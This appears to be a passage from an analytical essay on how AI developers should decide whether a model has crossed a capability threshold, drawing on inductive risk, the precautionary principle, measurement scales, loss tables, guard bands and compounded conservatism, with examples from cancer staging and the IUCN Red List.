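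Judging decisions one at a time by their worst probability can also mean missing a guaranteed gain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of two bets on a coin that could have any bias. One wins 15 on tails and loses 10 on heads, and the other does the reverse. Someone who judges each bet by its worst probability will refuse both, although taking both guarantees a profit of 5. A developer with several related decisions to make should therefore compare plans that cover all of them.

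New evidence can end the dispute. Suppose the developer runs the harder test from the previous section, which 90% of dangerous models and 20% of safe ones pass. If the model fails, the experts' range of 1% to 15% falls to about 0.1% to 2.2%, and all of them should round down. If it passes, the range rises to about 4.3% to 44%, and only those near the bottom would still round down. But a range of 0% to 100% would stay the same after either result, so a developer that claims to know nothing about the probability cannot narrow its range by testing.

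### Whether evaluators should do the rounding

Decision-makers can use these rules to choose what to do with the evidence. But the evaluators who produce that evidence also have to decide what to conclude from it. Philosophers disagree about whether evaluators can do so without judging how bad each possible error would be. Carl Hempel used the term "inductive risk" for the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis.

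Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that scientists cannot avoid value judgments when they accept a hypothesis. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so they must decide that it is strong enough, and how strong it needs to be depends on how serious a mistake would be. For example, people want more certainty that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

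Jeffrey replied that scientists should report the probabilities of hypotheses, rather than accept or reject them, and let other people decide how to act. The evidence that a batch of polio vaccine contains no active virus might be good enough for inoculating pet monkeys but too weak for inoculating children, so no single verdict would suit both uses. AI evaluators face the same difficulty. In the previous section, a 15% chance of a crossing justified effective safeguards but not ones that avert much less harm. An evaluator who reported only "crossed" or "not crossed" would give the wrong advice for one of those decisions.

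Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 15% accepts the hypothesis that it is 15%, which again requires deciding that the evidence is good enough. Jeffrey denied that scientists need to accept that hypothesis either, but he considered the objection one of the most serious difficulties for his view.

Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, makes the more practical argument that evaluators have to weigh the consequences of errors long before they have a probability to report. Her main example is a 1978 study by toxicologists at Dow Chemical, who gave rats dioxin for two years and then looked for liver tumours. Pathologists evaluated the same slides in 1978, 1980 and 1990, and counted a different number of tumours each time. In 1990 a panel of seven resorted to majority votes. Dioxin looks more dangerous if pathologists call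 borderline growths malignant rather than benign. The 1990 count led Maine to relax its dioxin regulation.

Hiding the doses from the pathologists might not have spread their errors evenly between treated and untreated rats, because they could recognize the rats on higher doses by signs of poisoning in the liver. Most of the borderline growths were in those rats.

AI evaluators make similar choices when they decide whether a partly correct laboratory protocol counts as a success or whether to discard a run in which the model refused. Suppose a model makes 200 attempts at a task, of which 80 clearly succeed, 90 clearly fail and 30 are borderline. Its success rate is 40% if the evaluators count the borderline attempts as failures and 55% if they count them as successes. Evaluators who publish only one of those figures have already made part of the decision about how to classify the model.

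Later philosophers have mostly strengthened the case that such judgements are unavoidable. Steele's *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments* argues that science advisers have to make them for practical reasons, and *Inductive Risk, Science, and Values* (Hicks, Magnus and Wright, 2019) argues that no formal method can resolve every trade-off in an inquiry. These arguments do not defeat Jeffrey's point about the final verdict. Evaluators can publish both success rates and a range of probabilities, and leave the rounding to the decision-maker, who can then see how much of the result depends on the borderline attempts.

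### The precautionary principle

Many people would settle doubtful cases with the precautionary principle, which has shaped environmental law since the 1980s. According to the 1992 Rio Declaration, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. The stronger Wingspread Declaration of 1998 puts the burden of proof on those who propose a risky activity. For a borderline model, the Rio version would stop a developer from using inconclusive tests as an excuse to delay safeguards, while the Wingspread version would require the developer to show that the model was safe.

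The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003), objects that strong versions of the precautionary principle give no direction at all, because precautions also carry risks. If any possible threat to health justifies a precaution, a developer has a reason to block biology questions, since the answers might help someone make a weapon, and a reason to allow them, since blocking them might delay a vaccine. Sunstein thinks the principle seems to give an answer only because people overlook some of the risks. For instance, they dislike losses more than they value equal gains, and may concentrate on a terrible outcome without asking how likely it is. In *The Precautionary Principle as a Basis for Decision Making* (2005), Sunstein recommends balancing costs against benefits instead.

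Steel defends a version of the precautionary principle meant to survive this objection. It rules out decision procedures that scientific uncertainty can paralyse. Anyone applying it must state how much evidence of what kind of harm would justify which precaution. The precaution must also be proportionate. For Steel, this means that the standard that justifies a precaution must not also count against it, and that people should prefer the least costly of the precautions that pass this test.

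One possible standard is that preventive action is justified when there is scientific evidence that something contributes to mass deaths. Classifiers that block some biology questions would be consistent with this standard, provided there was no similar evidence that blocking those questions would also contribute to mass deaths. Withholding every capable model might be inconsistent with it if there were good evidence that the models were speeding up treatments for a major disease. The OECD's *Understanding and Applying the Precautionary Principle in the Energy Transition* treats precaution as a "continuous variable", which allows responses between doing nothing and a ban.

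The cut-off formula can also account for Sunstein's point, because F should include any harm the safeguards cause. If blocking legitimate research would cause 3 units of expected harm, F rises from 1 to 4 and the cut-off rises from 5% to 20%. A 15% chance that the model crosses the threshold would no longer justify those safeguards, though it might justify narrower ones.

Proportionality is harder to apply when nobody can estimate these harms. A reviewer in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* complains that Steel's *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* never makes clear what counts as a catastrophe, or how to compare a catastrophe for health with one for the economy. The reviewer also worries that if scientists interpret their data cautiously and regulators then apply a cautious rule to the result, they will count the same harm more than once.

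### Who should have to prove what

There is a serious case for putting the burden of proof on those who claim that a model is dangerous. An essay from the Hoover Institution argues that most new technologies that introduce risks still bring net benefits because they reduce other, often greater hazards, as blood transfusions and air bags do. If AI models are similar, presuming that they are dangerous would do more harm than good.

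Proving that a model is safe may also be impossible. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) points out that a test can show that a model has an ability, but failing to find an ability doesn't show that it is absent. A developer could therefore test for years without proving that a model is safe, even though one convincing demonstration could prove that it is dangerous. If developers had to prove safety, they would have to restrict every model that anyone suspected, however weak the grounds.

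Much depends on the standard of proof, though. Requiring 95% certainty that a model is dangerous makes sense only if a false alarm is 19 times as bad as a miss, the reverse of the costs in the example. Even a "more likely than not" standard treats the two errors as equally bad.

Ordinary statistical practice can make the burden heavier than it looks. Suppose an uplift trial has 50 novices in each group, and access to the model raises their true success rate from 20% to 35%. At the conventional 5% significance level, the trial would miss that improvement about 60% of the time. Douglas makes the same point about the dioxin study, which had 50 rats at each dose and could not have detected one extra cancer per hundred rats. The significance level limits false alarms, but a developer that reports "no significant uplift" from a small trial may have had a very high chance of missing a real improvement.

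The argument for putting the burden of proof on developers is that they have the information. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) borrows this argument from Judge Weeramantry, who reasoned in his dissent in the *Nuclear Tests* case that the party causing a threat may hold most of the evidence about it. An outside critic may have no access to a version of the model without safeguards, and so may be unable to show whether the model crosses the threshold. The paper also describes a weaker reading of the precautionary principle, under which doubt permits restrictions but does not require them.

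Developers can be required to produce evidence without having to prove that a model is safe. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) argues that documentation and risk assessments are generally much less burdensome than substantive restrictions, and that the major developers have already committed to some of the most demanding of these measures. The cut-off probability determines how strong the evidence must be. If the cut-off is 5% and a model has a 15% chance of having crossed the threshold, its developer needs evidence that brings that chance below 5%.

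## What an ordered scale of levels does and does not allow

The examples so far have had a single threshold, but many frameworks have more than one. OpenAI's has a Critical level above High, so a model can be below High, at High or at Critical. These levels form an ordinal scale, which has an order but no defined distances. When the evidence leaves doubt between the three levels, an evaluator therefore can't round to the nearest one as they would with numbers. The number 2.4 rounds to 2 because it is 0.4 away from 2 and 0.6 away from 3, but nobody has defined how far High is from Critical.

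### Stevens's types of scale

The term comes from the psychologist S. S. Stevens. In the 1930s a British scientific committee spent seven years debating whether anyone could measure human sensation, and its 19 members never agreed. In *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, Stevens (1946) argued that the members were really disagreeing about what "measurement" meant. He proposed four types of scale, which differ in how freely people can change the numbers without losing information.

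| Scale | What the numbers show | Example | Changes that lose nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Which things are the same | Numbers on football shirts | Any swap that keeps different things distinct |
| Ordinal | Which thing has more | Hardness of minerals | Any change that keeps the order |
| Interval | How large the differences are | Temperature in Celsius | Multiplying by a positive constant, adding a constant |
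| Ratio | How many times larger one thing is | Length, weight | Multiplying by a positive constant |

A statement about measurements is therefore meaningful only if it stays true after any permitted change. *Statistics and Theory of Measurement* (1996) gives the example of length, which people can record in either inches or centimetres. If one table is twice as long as another, it is twice as long in both units. By contrast, 20°C is twice 10°C, but these temperatures are 68°F and 50°F, so "twice as hot" is meaningless on either scale.

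A statement about an ordinal scale is meaningful only if renumbering the levels, while keeping their order, doesn't change whether it is true. "This model is at a higher level than that one" meets this condition. "The step from below High to High is as big as the step from High to Critical" does not, because it is true if the levels are numbered 1, 2 and 3 but false if they are numbered 1, 11 and 12.

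Stevens concluded that the median and other percentiles suit ordinal scales, while means and standard deviations, strictly speaking, do not. He conceded, however, that psychologists often got fruitful results by averaging ordinal data, and said that the averages are wrong to the extent that the steps between levels are unequal.

### One model, two sets of labels

Suppose evaluators give a model a 55% chance of being below High, a 25% chance of being High and a 20% chance of being Critical. One developer codes the levels as 1, 2 and 3. The average is 0.55 × 1 + 0.25 × 2 + 0.20 × 3, or 1.65. This is closest to 2, so the developer classifies the model as High.

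A second developer codes the levels as 1, 11 and 12. The order is the same, but the average is now 0.55 + 2.75 + 2.40, or 5.7. This is closer to the code for below High (4.7 away) than to the code for High (5.3 away), so the second developer declares the model below High.

Percentiles avoid this problem. To find one, the developer starts at the lowest level and adds up the probabilities until the total reaches the chosen percentage. Here the running total is 55% at "below High", 80% at "High" and 100% at "Critical", whatever numbers are used to code the levels.

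| Method | Levels coded 1, 2, 3 | Levels coded 1, 11, 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Level nearest to the average | High | Below High |
| Median (50th percentile) | Below High | Below High |
| 75th percentile | High | High |
| 90th percentile | Critical | Critical |

As before, the 75th percentile corresponds to a cut-off probability of 25%. This model has a 45% chance of being at least High and a 20% chance of being Critical, so it passes the High threshold but not the Critical one. With the 90th percentile, the cut-off is 10% and the model passes both. The scale gives no reason to prefer one percentile over another, so the choice still depends on how bad each kind of error would be.

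### The case against Stevens's rules

According to *Levels of measurement and statistical analyses* (Williams, 2021), most psychology students still learn Stevens's rules. Many statisticians think the rules are bad advice, and *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading* (Velleman and Wilkinson, 1993) collects the objections.

In a story by the psychometrician Frederic Lord, a professor who sells football shirt numbers is accused of giving the freshmen low ones. The professor protests that the numbers are only labels. A statistician averages them anyway, and is right to, because the question is whether the freshmen's numbers are lower than chance would explain. Velleman and Wilkinson add the example of a raffle won by ticket number 126. One guest used the number first as a label, to check whether she had won, and then as a count, remarking that there didn't seem to be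 126 people in the room. The type of scale depends on the question being asked, so it can't be determined from the data alone.

The statistician John Tukey objected that real measurements seldom fit any type exactly. A slightly faulty weighing scale does not give true interval measurements, but an analyst who kept only the order of the weights would discard most of the information.

Tukey's point applies to capability levels too. In the example, the average is closest to the "below High" level only if the step from below High to High is more than four times as large as the step from High to Critical. Otherwise it is closest to High. A developer with good reason to think that neither step is more than four times as large as the other could use the average without worrying about the exact codes.

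Stevens is still right that the developer needs that reason. Velleman and Wilkinson themselves advise analysts to check, after reaching a conclusion, whether the scale it requires is plausible for the data. The conclusion "The average is 1.65, so the model is High" requires the steps between levels to be roughly similar in size. A framework that defines its levels in words gives no direct evidence about whether they are.

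They also quote a more useful starting point from the social scientist Louis Guttman: "What is required is a loss function to be minimized." A loss function assigns each possible error a number for how bad it is, and a developer who has one no longer needs to know the distances between levels.

### Putting a cost on each pair of levels

With three levels, there are nine combinations of the model's true level and the level the developer declares. Suppose, as in earlier examples, that the High safeguards cost 1 unit and prevent 20 of the 25 units of harm that a High model would do. A Critical model would do 100 units of harm, of which the High safeguards would prevent 60. The Critical safeguards cost another 10 units and would prevent 30 more units of harm from a Critical model, but they prevent no additional harm if the model is only High.

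| True level | Cost if declared below High | Cost if declared High | Cost if declared Critical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below High | 0 | 1 | 11 |
| High | 25 | 6 | 16 |
| Critical | 100 | 41 | 21 |

With probabilities of 55%, 25% and 20%, the expected loss is 26.25 for declaring the model below High, 10.25 for High and 14.25 for Critical, so the developer should declare it High. If the Critical safeguards added another 5 instead of 10, the expected loss for Critical would fall to 9.25, making it the better choice. Renaming the levels A, B and C, or red, amber and green, would not change any of these figures.

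A loss table can also set a different cut-off at each threshold, which a fixed percentile cannot. Take a second model with a 90% chance of being below High, an 8% chance of being High and a 2% chance of being Critical. The original table again favours declaring it High, at an expected loss of 2.2, against 4.0 for below High and 11.6 for Critical. No percentile gives High for both models, because it would have to be no higher than the 80th to keep the first model out of Critical and above the 90th to lift the second out of below High. The table's losses put the cut-off for rounding up to High at a probability of 5% or less, and for rounding up to Critical at 33%.

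The method requires the developer to judge how much worse one error is than another, and ranking the errors is not enough. If the developer squares every number in the table, the ranking stays the same, but the expected losses for the first model become about 2,156, 346 and 219, and Critical becomes the choice with the lowest expected loss. Judging the size of these differences is difficult, but people can at least argue about harm and expense in units such as lives and dollars, while the gap between High and Critical has no unit.

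### Putting the levels on a scale of ability

Another approach is to supply the missing distances between levels. The developer assumes that the levels are ranges of a single continuous ability, with cut-points separating below High, High and Critical.

Ordered probit is the standard statistical model of this kind. It treats the uncertainty about a model's ability as a bell curve around a central estimate μ. The probability that the model is at or below level k is then

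P(at or below level k) = Φ(c − μ),

where c is the cut-point at the top of that level, Φ is the share of a standard bell curve to the left of a given point, and the unit of ability is one standard deviation. For a model with a 55% chance of being below High and an 80% chance of being High or lower, the first cut-point is 0.13 standard deviations above the central estimate and the second is 0.84 above it. The developer can now say that the estimate falls just short of High and that the High level is about 0.7 standard deviations wide.

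Those distances depend on the assumed bell curve. If the uncertainty instead follows an exponential distribution, with most of the probability at low abilities and a long tail of high ones, the same three probabilities put the first cut-point 0.20 standard deviations below the average estimate. The average estimate now falls inside High. To know which answer to use, the developer would need evidence about the shape of the uncertainty, which the three probabilities don't provide.

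Item response models use more evidence, because they work from the result on each task. The simplest, the Rasch model, gives every AI model an ability θ and every task a difficulty b, both on the same scale. The chance of success is

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − b))).

A model whose ability equals the task's difficulty succeeds half the time. If its ability is one unit higher, it succeeds 73% of the time, rising to 88% at two units and 95% at three. A rise from 50% to 73% therefore represents the same gain in ability as a rise from 88% to 95%. By this measure, raw percentages understate progress near the top of a test. *S. S. Stevens Revisited* explains that Stevens himself regarded test scores as ordinal.

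An item response model can also put AI models that took different tests on one scale, if the tests share some tasks or some models took both. This might help compare Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which ranked in opposite orders on two versions of the Virology Capabilities Test.

The Rasch model assumes that one ability explains success on every task, and that tasks have the same order of difficulty for every AI model. These assumptions fail if a model has seen some of the answers in training or refuses some questions. If a model succeeds at every task, the results put no upper limit on its ability, so the method is least informative about the models of greatest concern to developers.

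Even with a well-measured ability scale, somebody has to judge where "significant help" to a novice begins and how much harm each level could cause. Equal steps in ability may not bring equal steps in harm, since a small gain could matter a great deal if it removes the last obstacle to building a weapon. The developer therefore still needs a loss table, or something like it, to choose the safeguards.

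### Why "one level up" is not a fixed margin

A developer might build in caution by treating a model as one level higher than the best estimate whenever its level is in doubt. The amount of protection this adds varies with how wide the levels are and where the model falls within its level.

Suppose High starts at 50 on an ability scale and Critical at 80, so the High safeguards are adequate for any ability up to 80. The rule moves a model with an estimated ability of 49 from below High up to High, which protects the developer if it has underestimated the model by as much as 31 points. The rule also moves a model with an estimated ability of 5 up to High, where the margin is 75 points, so the more capable model gets the smaller margin.

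Redrawing the scale also changes the margin, even if the written rule stays the same. If the developer split High into two levels at 60, the first model would move up only to the lower one, and its margin would fall from 31 points to 11. A developer that wants a constant margin has to state it in units of the test or of the underlying ability.

### Combining levels from different domains

Developers rate a model separately for biology, cybersecurity and other domains, and may want one overall level. Suppose a model is Critical in biology but below High in cybersecurity and in automating AI research. If below High, High and Critical are coded as 1, 2 and 3, the model's average is 1.67, which is nearest to High. If they are coded as 1, 11 and 12, which keeps the same order, the average is 4.67, which is nearest to below High.

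Averaging levels across domains would be misleading even with better codes, because a low level in one domain should not offset a high level in another. A model that is poor at hacking is no less able to help somebody make a pathogen. The median passes Stevens's test, because it is below High under any coding, but it also fails to show that the model is High in one domain.

The highest level is Critical under any coding, and it is useful for deciding how well to secure the model's weights. A thief who steals the weights gets all of the model's abilities, so security has to be good enough for the most dangerous of them. Classifiers that screen users' requests, by contrast, can be matched to each domain separately. But taking the highest level assumes that Critical in biology and Critical in cybersecurity call for comparable protection, and it hides how many domains reached that level.

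Pathologists have a way to avoid that last problem. When a patient has several tumours in one organ, the Royal College of Pathologists advises recording the highest category for tumour size and extent, with the number of tumours in brackets. T2(5) means five tumours, the most advanced of which is T2. In paired organs, such as the lungs, they classify each side's tumour independently.

A risk matrix is a grid that combines ordinal ratings of likelihood and severity, and each cell carries an overall rating such as low, medium or high. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) notes that people favour risk matrices when they have little data, and credits Anthony Cox with proving that the matrices can be worse than random.

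In a small example grid, a threat is unlikely if its probability is below 50% and minor if it would do less than 50 units of harm. The grid rates a threat low if it is unlikely and minor, high if it is likely and severe, and medium otherwise.

| Threat | Probability | Harm | Expected harm | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 35 | 14 | Low |
| B | 60% | 15 | 9 | Medium |
| C | 15% | 60 | 9 | Medium |

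Threat A has the largest expected harm and the lowest rating. In each row, the percentage and the harm add up to 75. For any set of threats with that property, every threat rated low on the grid has a larger expected harm than any threat rated medium. Someone who used the grid to rank a low-rated threat against a medium-rated one would always be wrong, whereas a coin toss would be right half the time.

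The reversal happens because the more probable threats in this set do less harm. AI misuse could easily follow that pattern if crude attacks are common and the most destructive ones rarely succeed. A developer that has estimates of probability and harm should multiply them directly instead of first converting them to ratings.

### Written rules for doubtful cases in medicine and conservation

The Frontier Model Forum says that how to determine whether a model has crossed a threshold is still an open question. Doctors and conservationists have used ordered scales for decades and have written rules for doubtful cases, but one field's rules favor the higher level and the other's favor the lower.

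Doctors describe how far a cancer has spread with the TNM system. T is the size and extent of the main tumour, N is spread to nearby lymph nodes and M is spread to distant parts of the body. The Union for International Cancer Control (UICC) publishes the system, and its rule is to choose the less advanced category when in doubt. In an example from UICC's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2025), an ultrasound scan shows a spot on the liver that may or may not be a metastasis, and the doctor should record M0, meaning no distant spread. Similarly, a staging guide from IARC, the World Health Organization's cancer agency, advises cancer registries to assume no metastases if a patient's record has no information about them. UICC (2025) has since published a ninth edition of TNM, and in July 2026 its *TNM Help Desk* was still directing people with staging questions to the FAQ.

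In the FAQ, UICC also rules out numerical rounding of tumour sizes, so a tumour of 10.3 mm does not count as 1 cm. Its American counterpart, the AJCC, does round, so the two bodies occasionally put the same tumour in different categories. Under UICC's approach, a tumour can be very close to a boundary without being a doubtful case. Similarly, an AI model's score just above a cutoff is doubtful only if the measurement error is large enough to have put it there.

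The purpose of TNM helps to explain its rule. *TNM-O*, a paper on computerised staging, lists six aims, including planning treatment, predicting outcomes and evaluating the results of treatment. Comparisons of results are only fair if every hospital handles doubtful cases in the same way. Suppose two hospitals each have 90 patients who clearly have no metastases, 50 who clearly have them and 10 who are doubtful, and that 80%, 20% and 50% of these groups survive. If the first hospital records its doubtful patients as M0, it will report survival rates of 77% for M0 and 20% for M1. If the second records them as M1, it will report 80% and 25%. The second hospital's rates are higher in both categories, although overall survival is the same at both hospitals.

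That argument supports a fixed rule, but a rule to round up would satisfy it equally well. Doctors probably round down because of the consequences for the patient. A doctor who wrongly records a metastasis may give up on surgery that could have cured the cancer, whereas a doctor who records M0 can still order another scan of the liver. Both kinds of error also harm the same person, unlike misses and false alarms in AI classification.

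The Red List of the International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN) sorts species by extinction risk. Its three threatened categories are Vulnerable, Endangered and Critically Endangered. *Three decades of classifying threatened species* (Akçakaya, Milner-Gulland and colleagues, 2026) reports that by 2025 assessors had classified 172,620 species and found 48,646 of them threatened. Good data are rare, so the system has detailed rules for uncertainty.

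Under the current guidelines (IUCN, 2024), assessors give a best estimate and a range of plausible values for quantities such as population size. They work out which categories that range covers, list the species under one of them, and record the full range and their attitude to risk in the supporting documents. That attitude should be "precautionary but realistic". If the plausible values span two or more threatened categories, the guidelines recommend the higher one, but they warn against worst-case reasoning.

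How cautious this is in practice depends on which part of the guidelines an assessor follows. They suggest a 90% interval as the plausible range. An assessor who always lists the highest category in that interval will round up whenever the species has more than about a 5% chance of belonging there. But the guidelines also recommend a risk tolerance of 0.40 to 0.49, which suggests departing only slightly from the median, on the cautious side. For the AI model with probabilities of 55%, 25% and 20%, the first approach would give Critical. The second would fall around the border between below High and High if the developer treated risk tolerance as a percentile. The TNM rule would give below High.

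IUCN also tells assessors to use the same risk tolerance for every species, regardless of its importance or the cost of saving it. Governments and charities consider those factors later, when they decide what to protect first. This keeps the Red List consistent, and it is possible because a listing assesses risk and does not by itself commit anyone to a particular response. An AI developer's determination does commit the developer to a response, because the level sets the safeguards. The developer therefore has to consider costs when it declares a level, unless it separates assessing the evidence from choosing safeguards, as the Red List does.

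In either case it can copy the practice of recording the range. Outsiders learn much more from "High; plausible range below High to Critical" than from "High". Recording the range is especially useful when the plausible levels are not next to each other. This sometimes happens on the Red List because a species' category can depend on whether it meets one disputed criterion. For example, a species might be either Endangered or Near Threatened, which is two categories lower. IUCN asks assessors to record both and explain their choice, and allows them to choose Vulnerable, the category in between.

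The same thing could happen with an AI model if everything depended on one disputed trial. Suppose the model has a 70% chance of being below High, a 30% chance of being Critical and no chance of being High. Under the loss table above, declaring it below High has an expected loss of 30, declaring it Critical 14 and declaring it High 13. High is the best choice even though no evaluator believes it is the true level, because the High safeguards impose little burden and would still avert most of the harm from a Critical model. A reader who saw only "High" would misunderstand what the evaluators had found.

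## Safety buffers, conservative tests and how caution adds up

The cut-off formula and the loss table both start from the evaluators' probabilities. The people who designed and ran the tests have often done some rounding up before a developer uses these tools to decide whether to round up. Weak elicitation and infrequent testing have the opposite effect, leading to underestimates of the model's capabilities. A developer needs to know the size of both effects to tell how cautious its final decision is.

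### Caution before the final decision

METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for companies whose models are not yet among the most capable, builds in caution at several points. Evaluators choose tests that can rule out dangerous abilities, then try hard to get the model to pass them, using further training, better tools or several copies working together. For each danger, the company publishes its best estimate of how a dangerous model would score, along with a lower score, the early warning threshold, below which it is confident that a model is not dangerous. If the company can't rule out a dangerous ability, it must apply the safeguards or halt development and deployment until it can.

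A safety buffer is a deliberate gap between the test result that triggers a response and the level of capability thought dangerous. An early warning threshold can serve as an alert threshold, which is a test result that triggers closer assessment and is set below a capability threshold. Google's framework also has alert thresholds, while OpenAI's treats test results as lower bounds on a model's ability.

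These precautions can add up to more caution than anyone intended. Suppose a developer believes a model would be dangerous if it could solve 70% of a set of realistic laboratory problems on the first attempt, and the model it is testing can solve 40%.

| Step | Effect | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Model's true success rate on realistic problems | | 40% |
| Testers use easier problems as a stand-in | Adds 8 points | 48% |
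| They count the best of three attempts | Adds 10 points | 58% |
| They report the upper confidence limit (the 95th percentile, with a standard error of 7 points) | Adds 11.5 points | 69.5% |
| The developer compares this with an alert threshold of 60% instead of 70% | Lowers the bar by 10 points | 9.5 points over |

The model goes to closer assessment, and if that is inconclusive, the developer's rule is to round up and classify it as above the capability threshold. The four steps add up to 39.5 points, so the developer would do the same with any model that could solve more than 30.5% of the realistic problems. No step contributes more than 11.5 points, and the people responsible for one step may not know about the others.

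Some of these steps only make the test more realistic. In its template, METR asks testers to match the effort of a malicious actor who has the model's weights and code. Elicitation up to that level corrects an underestimate of the danger. Elicitation exaggerates the danger only if it goes beyond what attackers could do.

Counting the best of several attempts can also be realistic. A model that succeeds in 30% of its attempts at a task has an 83% chance of succeeding at least once in five. The 83% figure applies to a hacker who can see at once whether an attack worked, but it is misleading for a novice in a laboratory who can't tell which of five protocols is right and would lose weeks on each wrong one.

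### Guard bands

Inspectors who check whether products meet a specification face a similar problem, because their instruments are imprecise. OIML's *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012), an international guide to such decisions, notes that an item measured exactly at the limit has about a 50% chance of being over it. Inspectors can reduce this risk by accepting only items that measure within a stricter limit. The guide calls the gap between the two limits a guard band.

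Its width is usually a multiple of the measurement uncertainty. If u is the standard uncertainty, which plays the same role as a standard error, then the expanded uncertainty U is 2u, and the guard band is

w = rU,

where the multiplier r sets the degree of caution. A common choice is r = 1. If the uncertainty follows a bell curve, an accepted item then has at most a 2.3% chance of being over the limit. ILAC's *Guidelines on Decision Rules and Statements of Conformity* (2019), written for testing laboratories, describes a guard band as a safety factor and lists the widths that correspond to different levels of risk.

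For the laboratory problems, the limit is 70% and the standard error is 7 points, so U is 14 points. The table applies four guard bands from ILAC's list. The last column gives the chance of a false alarm for a safe model whose true success rate is 50%.

| Guard band | Highest score accepted as safe | Maximum chance that an accepted model is dangerous | False alarms for a model at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
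| None | 70% | 50% | 0.2% |
| 0.83U (11.6 points) | 58.4% | 5% | 12% |
| U (14 points) | 56% | 2.3% | 20% |
| 1.5U (21 points) | 49% | 0.1% | 56% |

The 0.83U band is the 5% cut-off probability expressed in test points. A score of 60% is above 58.4%, so the developer should round the model up, as before. Wider bands prevent more misses, but at 1.5U the developer would round up more than half of the models whose true success rate is 50%.

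A longer test eases this trade-off. If it halves the standard error to 3.5 points, the 0.83U band shrinks to 5.8 points. The developer could then accept any score up to 64.2% and would almost never raise a false alarm about a model at 50%.

A guard band can also go on the other side of the limit when a false alarm is the worse error. OIML gives the example of police who want to be 99.9% sure that a driver has broken a speed limit of 100 km/h. If their radar has a standard uncertainty of 2%, they should issue a ticket only at a measured speed of 107 km/h or more. An AI developer might similarly want to be 80% sure that a model has crossed a threshold before halting development. It would then wait for a score of about 76% on the laboratory problems.

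ILAC expects laboratories and their customers to agree on the rule before measuring. A model that scores 57% passes with a band of 0.83U and fails with a band of U, so a developer that chose the band after seeing the score could get the result it wanted. ILAC also says that further guard bands are unnecessary where the limit already contains one. The developer in the first example set its alert threshold 10 points below the dangerous level and then added 11.5 points to the score for measurement error. If the 10 points were also meant to cover measurement error, the developer counted that error twice.

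These calculations treat the test score as the only evidence about the model. They also cover only random error, because OIML assumes that inspectors have already corrected for every significant systematic error they know of. A test with 10,000 problems would need a very narrow guard band, but it could still badly underestimate a model if the testers gave the model poor tools.

### How separate margins compound

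Caution builds up faster when an estimate is the product of several uncertain quantities. Anterola and colleagues, for example, calculate the harm figure M from the number of attacks, their chance of success and the harm from each successful attack. A careful evaluator might use a high estimate, such as the 95th percentile, for all three.

Bogen (1994), in *A Note on Compounded Conservatism*, shows that multiplying 95th-percentile estimates gives a result more extreme than a 95th percentile. Suppose three quantities are independent and lognormal, meaning that their logarithms follow bell curves. If each logarithm has standard deviation σ, its 95th percentile is 1.645σ above its median. Multiplying the quantities adds their logarithms, so the logarithm of the product of the three high estimates is 3 × 1.645σ, or 4.935σ, above the median.

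The standard deviation of the sum grows more slowly, because independent errors partly cancel. It is √3 × σ, or about 1.732σ. The estimate is therefore

4.935σ / 1.732σ ≈ 2.85

standard deviations above the median, which is about the 99.8th percentile. The evaluator set out to accept a 1 in 20 chance that the true figure was higher, but the actual chance is about 1 in 450.

The size of the overestimate depends on the spread. If each 95th percentile is 5 times the median, the evaluator's figure is 125 times the median of the product. The product's true 95th percentile is about 16 times its median, and the expected harm, which the cut-off formula uses, is about 4.2 times the median. The evaluator has therefore overstated M about thirtyfold, so a developer whose cut-off should be 5% would use one of about 0.17%.

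Compounding is weaker when the quantities rise and fall together. Well-funded attackers, for instance, may both make more attempts and succeed more often. If the three quantities were perfectly correlated, the product of their 95th percentiles would equal the 95th percentile of the product. An evaluator can avoid compounding by simulating the whole distribution and choosing a percentile once, at the end. *Measures of Compounding Conservatism in Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (Cullen, 1994) describes a growing use of such simulations in place of single estimates.

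### How hidden caution distorts priorities

*The Perils of Prudence* (Nichols and Zeckhauser, 1986), the best-known critique of this kind of caution, examined how the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated cancer risks. The agency's assessors counted benign tumours along with malignant ones, used results from the most sensitive animals tested, and often assumed that factories ran at full capacity. Each choice looked prudent by itself. But if a risk is the product of five factors and assessors double each one, their estimate is 32 times too high.

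Nichols and Zeckhauser objected mainly that the exaggeration was uneven. Suppose substance A is twice as dangerous as substance B, but assessors overstate A's risk by a factor of 2 and B's by a factor of 10. B will look two and a half times as dangerous as A, and officials who act on those figures may control the wrong one. Some officials may also learn that the estimates are inflated and start to discount all of them.

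Capability tests could mislead developers in the same way. Suppose a model's true score is 50% in both biology and cybersecurity, and every test has an independent standard error of 7 points. If the developer runs ten biology tests and two cybersecurity tests and uses the highest score in each domain, it should expect about 61% for biology and 54% for cybersecurity. Biology looks more dangerous only because the developer tested it more. The developer might then spend its safeguards budget on biology when cybersecurity needed it just as much.

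Nichols and Zeckhauser recommended that scientists report a range of estimates with the probability of each, and that officials base most decisions on the expected value. They argued that if society particularly wants to avoid cancer deaths, officials should give those deaths more weight when choosing a policy, without changing the risk estimate. The cut-off formula is consistent with this advice because it includes the severity of a miss in the costs, not in the probability.

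*Risk Assessment at OSHA*, a letter replying to the essay, disputes this description and maintains that the US workplace safety agency relied on best estimates of risk. Some members of a National Academies committee later argued that the EPA's default assumptions should be scientifically plausible and also conservative enough to protect public health where the science was uncertain.

### Errors that nobody modelled

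The strongest reason for keeping a margin is that the calculation itself may be wrong. Hansson (2006), in *Safe Design*, explains that engineers use safety factors partly to cover heavier loads and weaker materials than they expected, to which they can sometimes assign probabilities. They also use them to protect against mistaken theories, unknown ways of failing and human error. It is hard to see how engineers could account for the chance that a calculation is wrong within the calculation itself.

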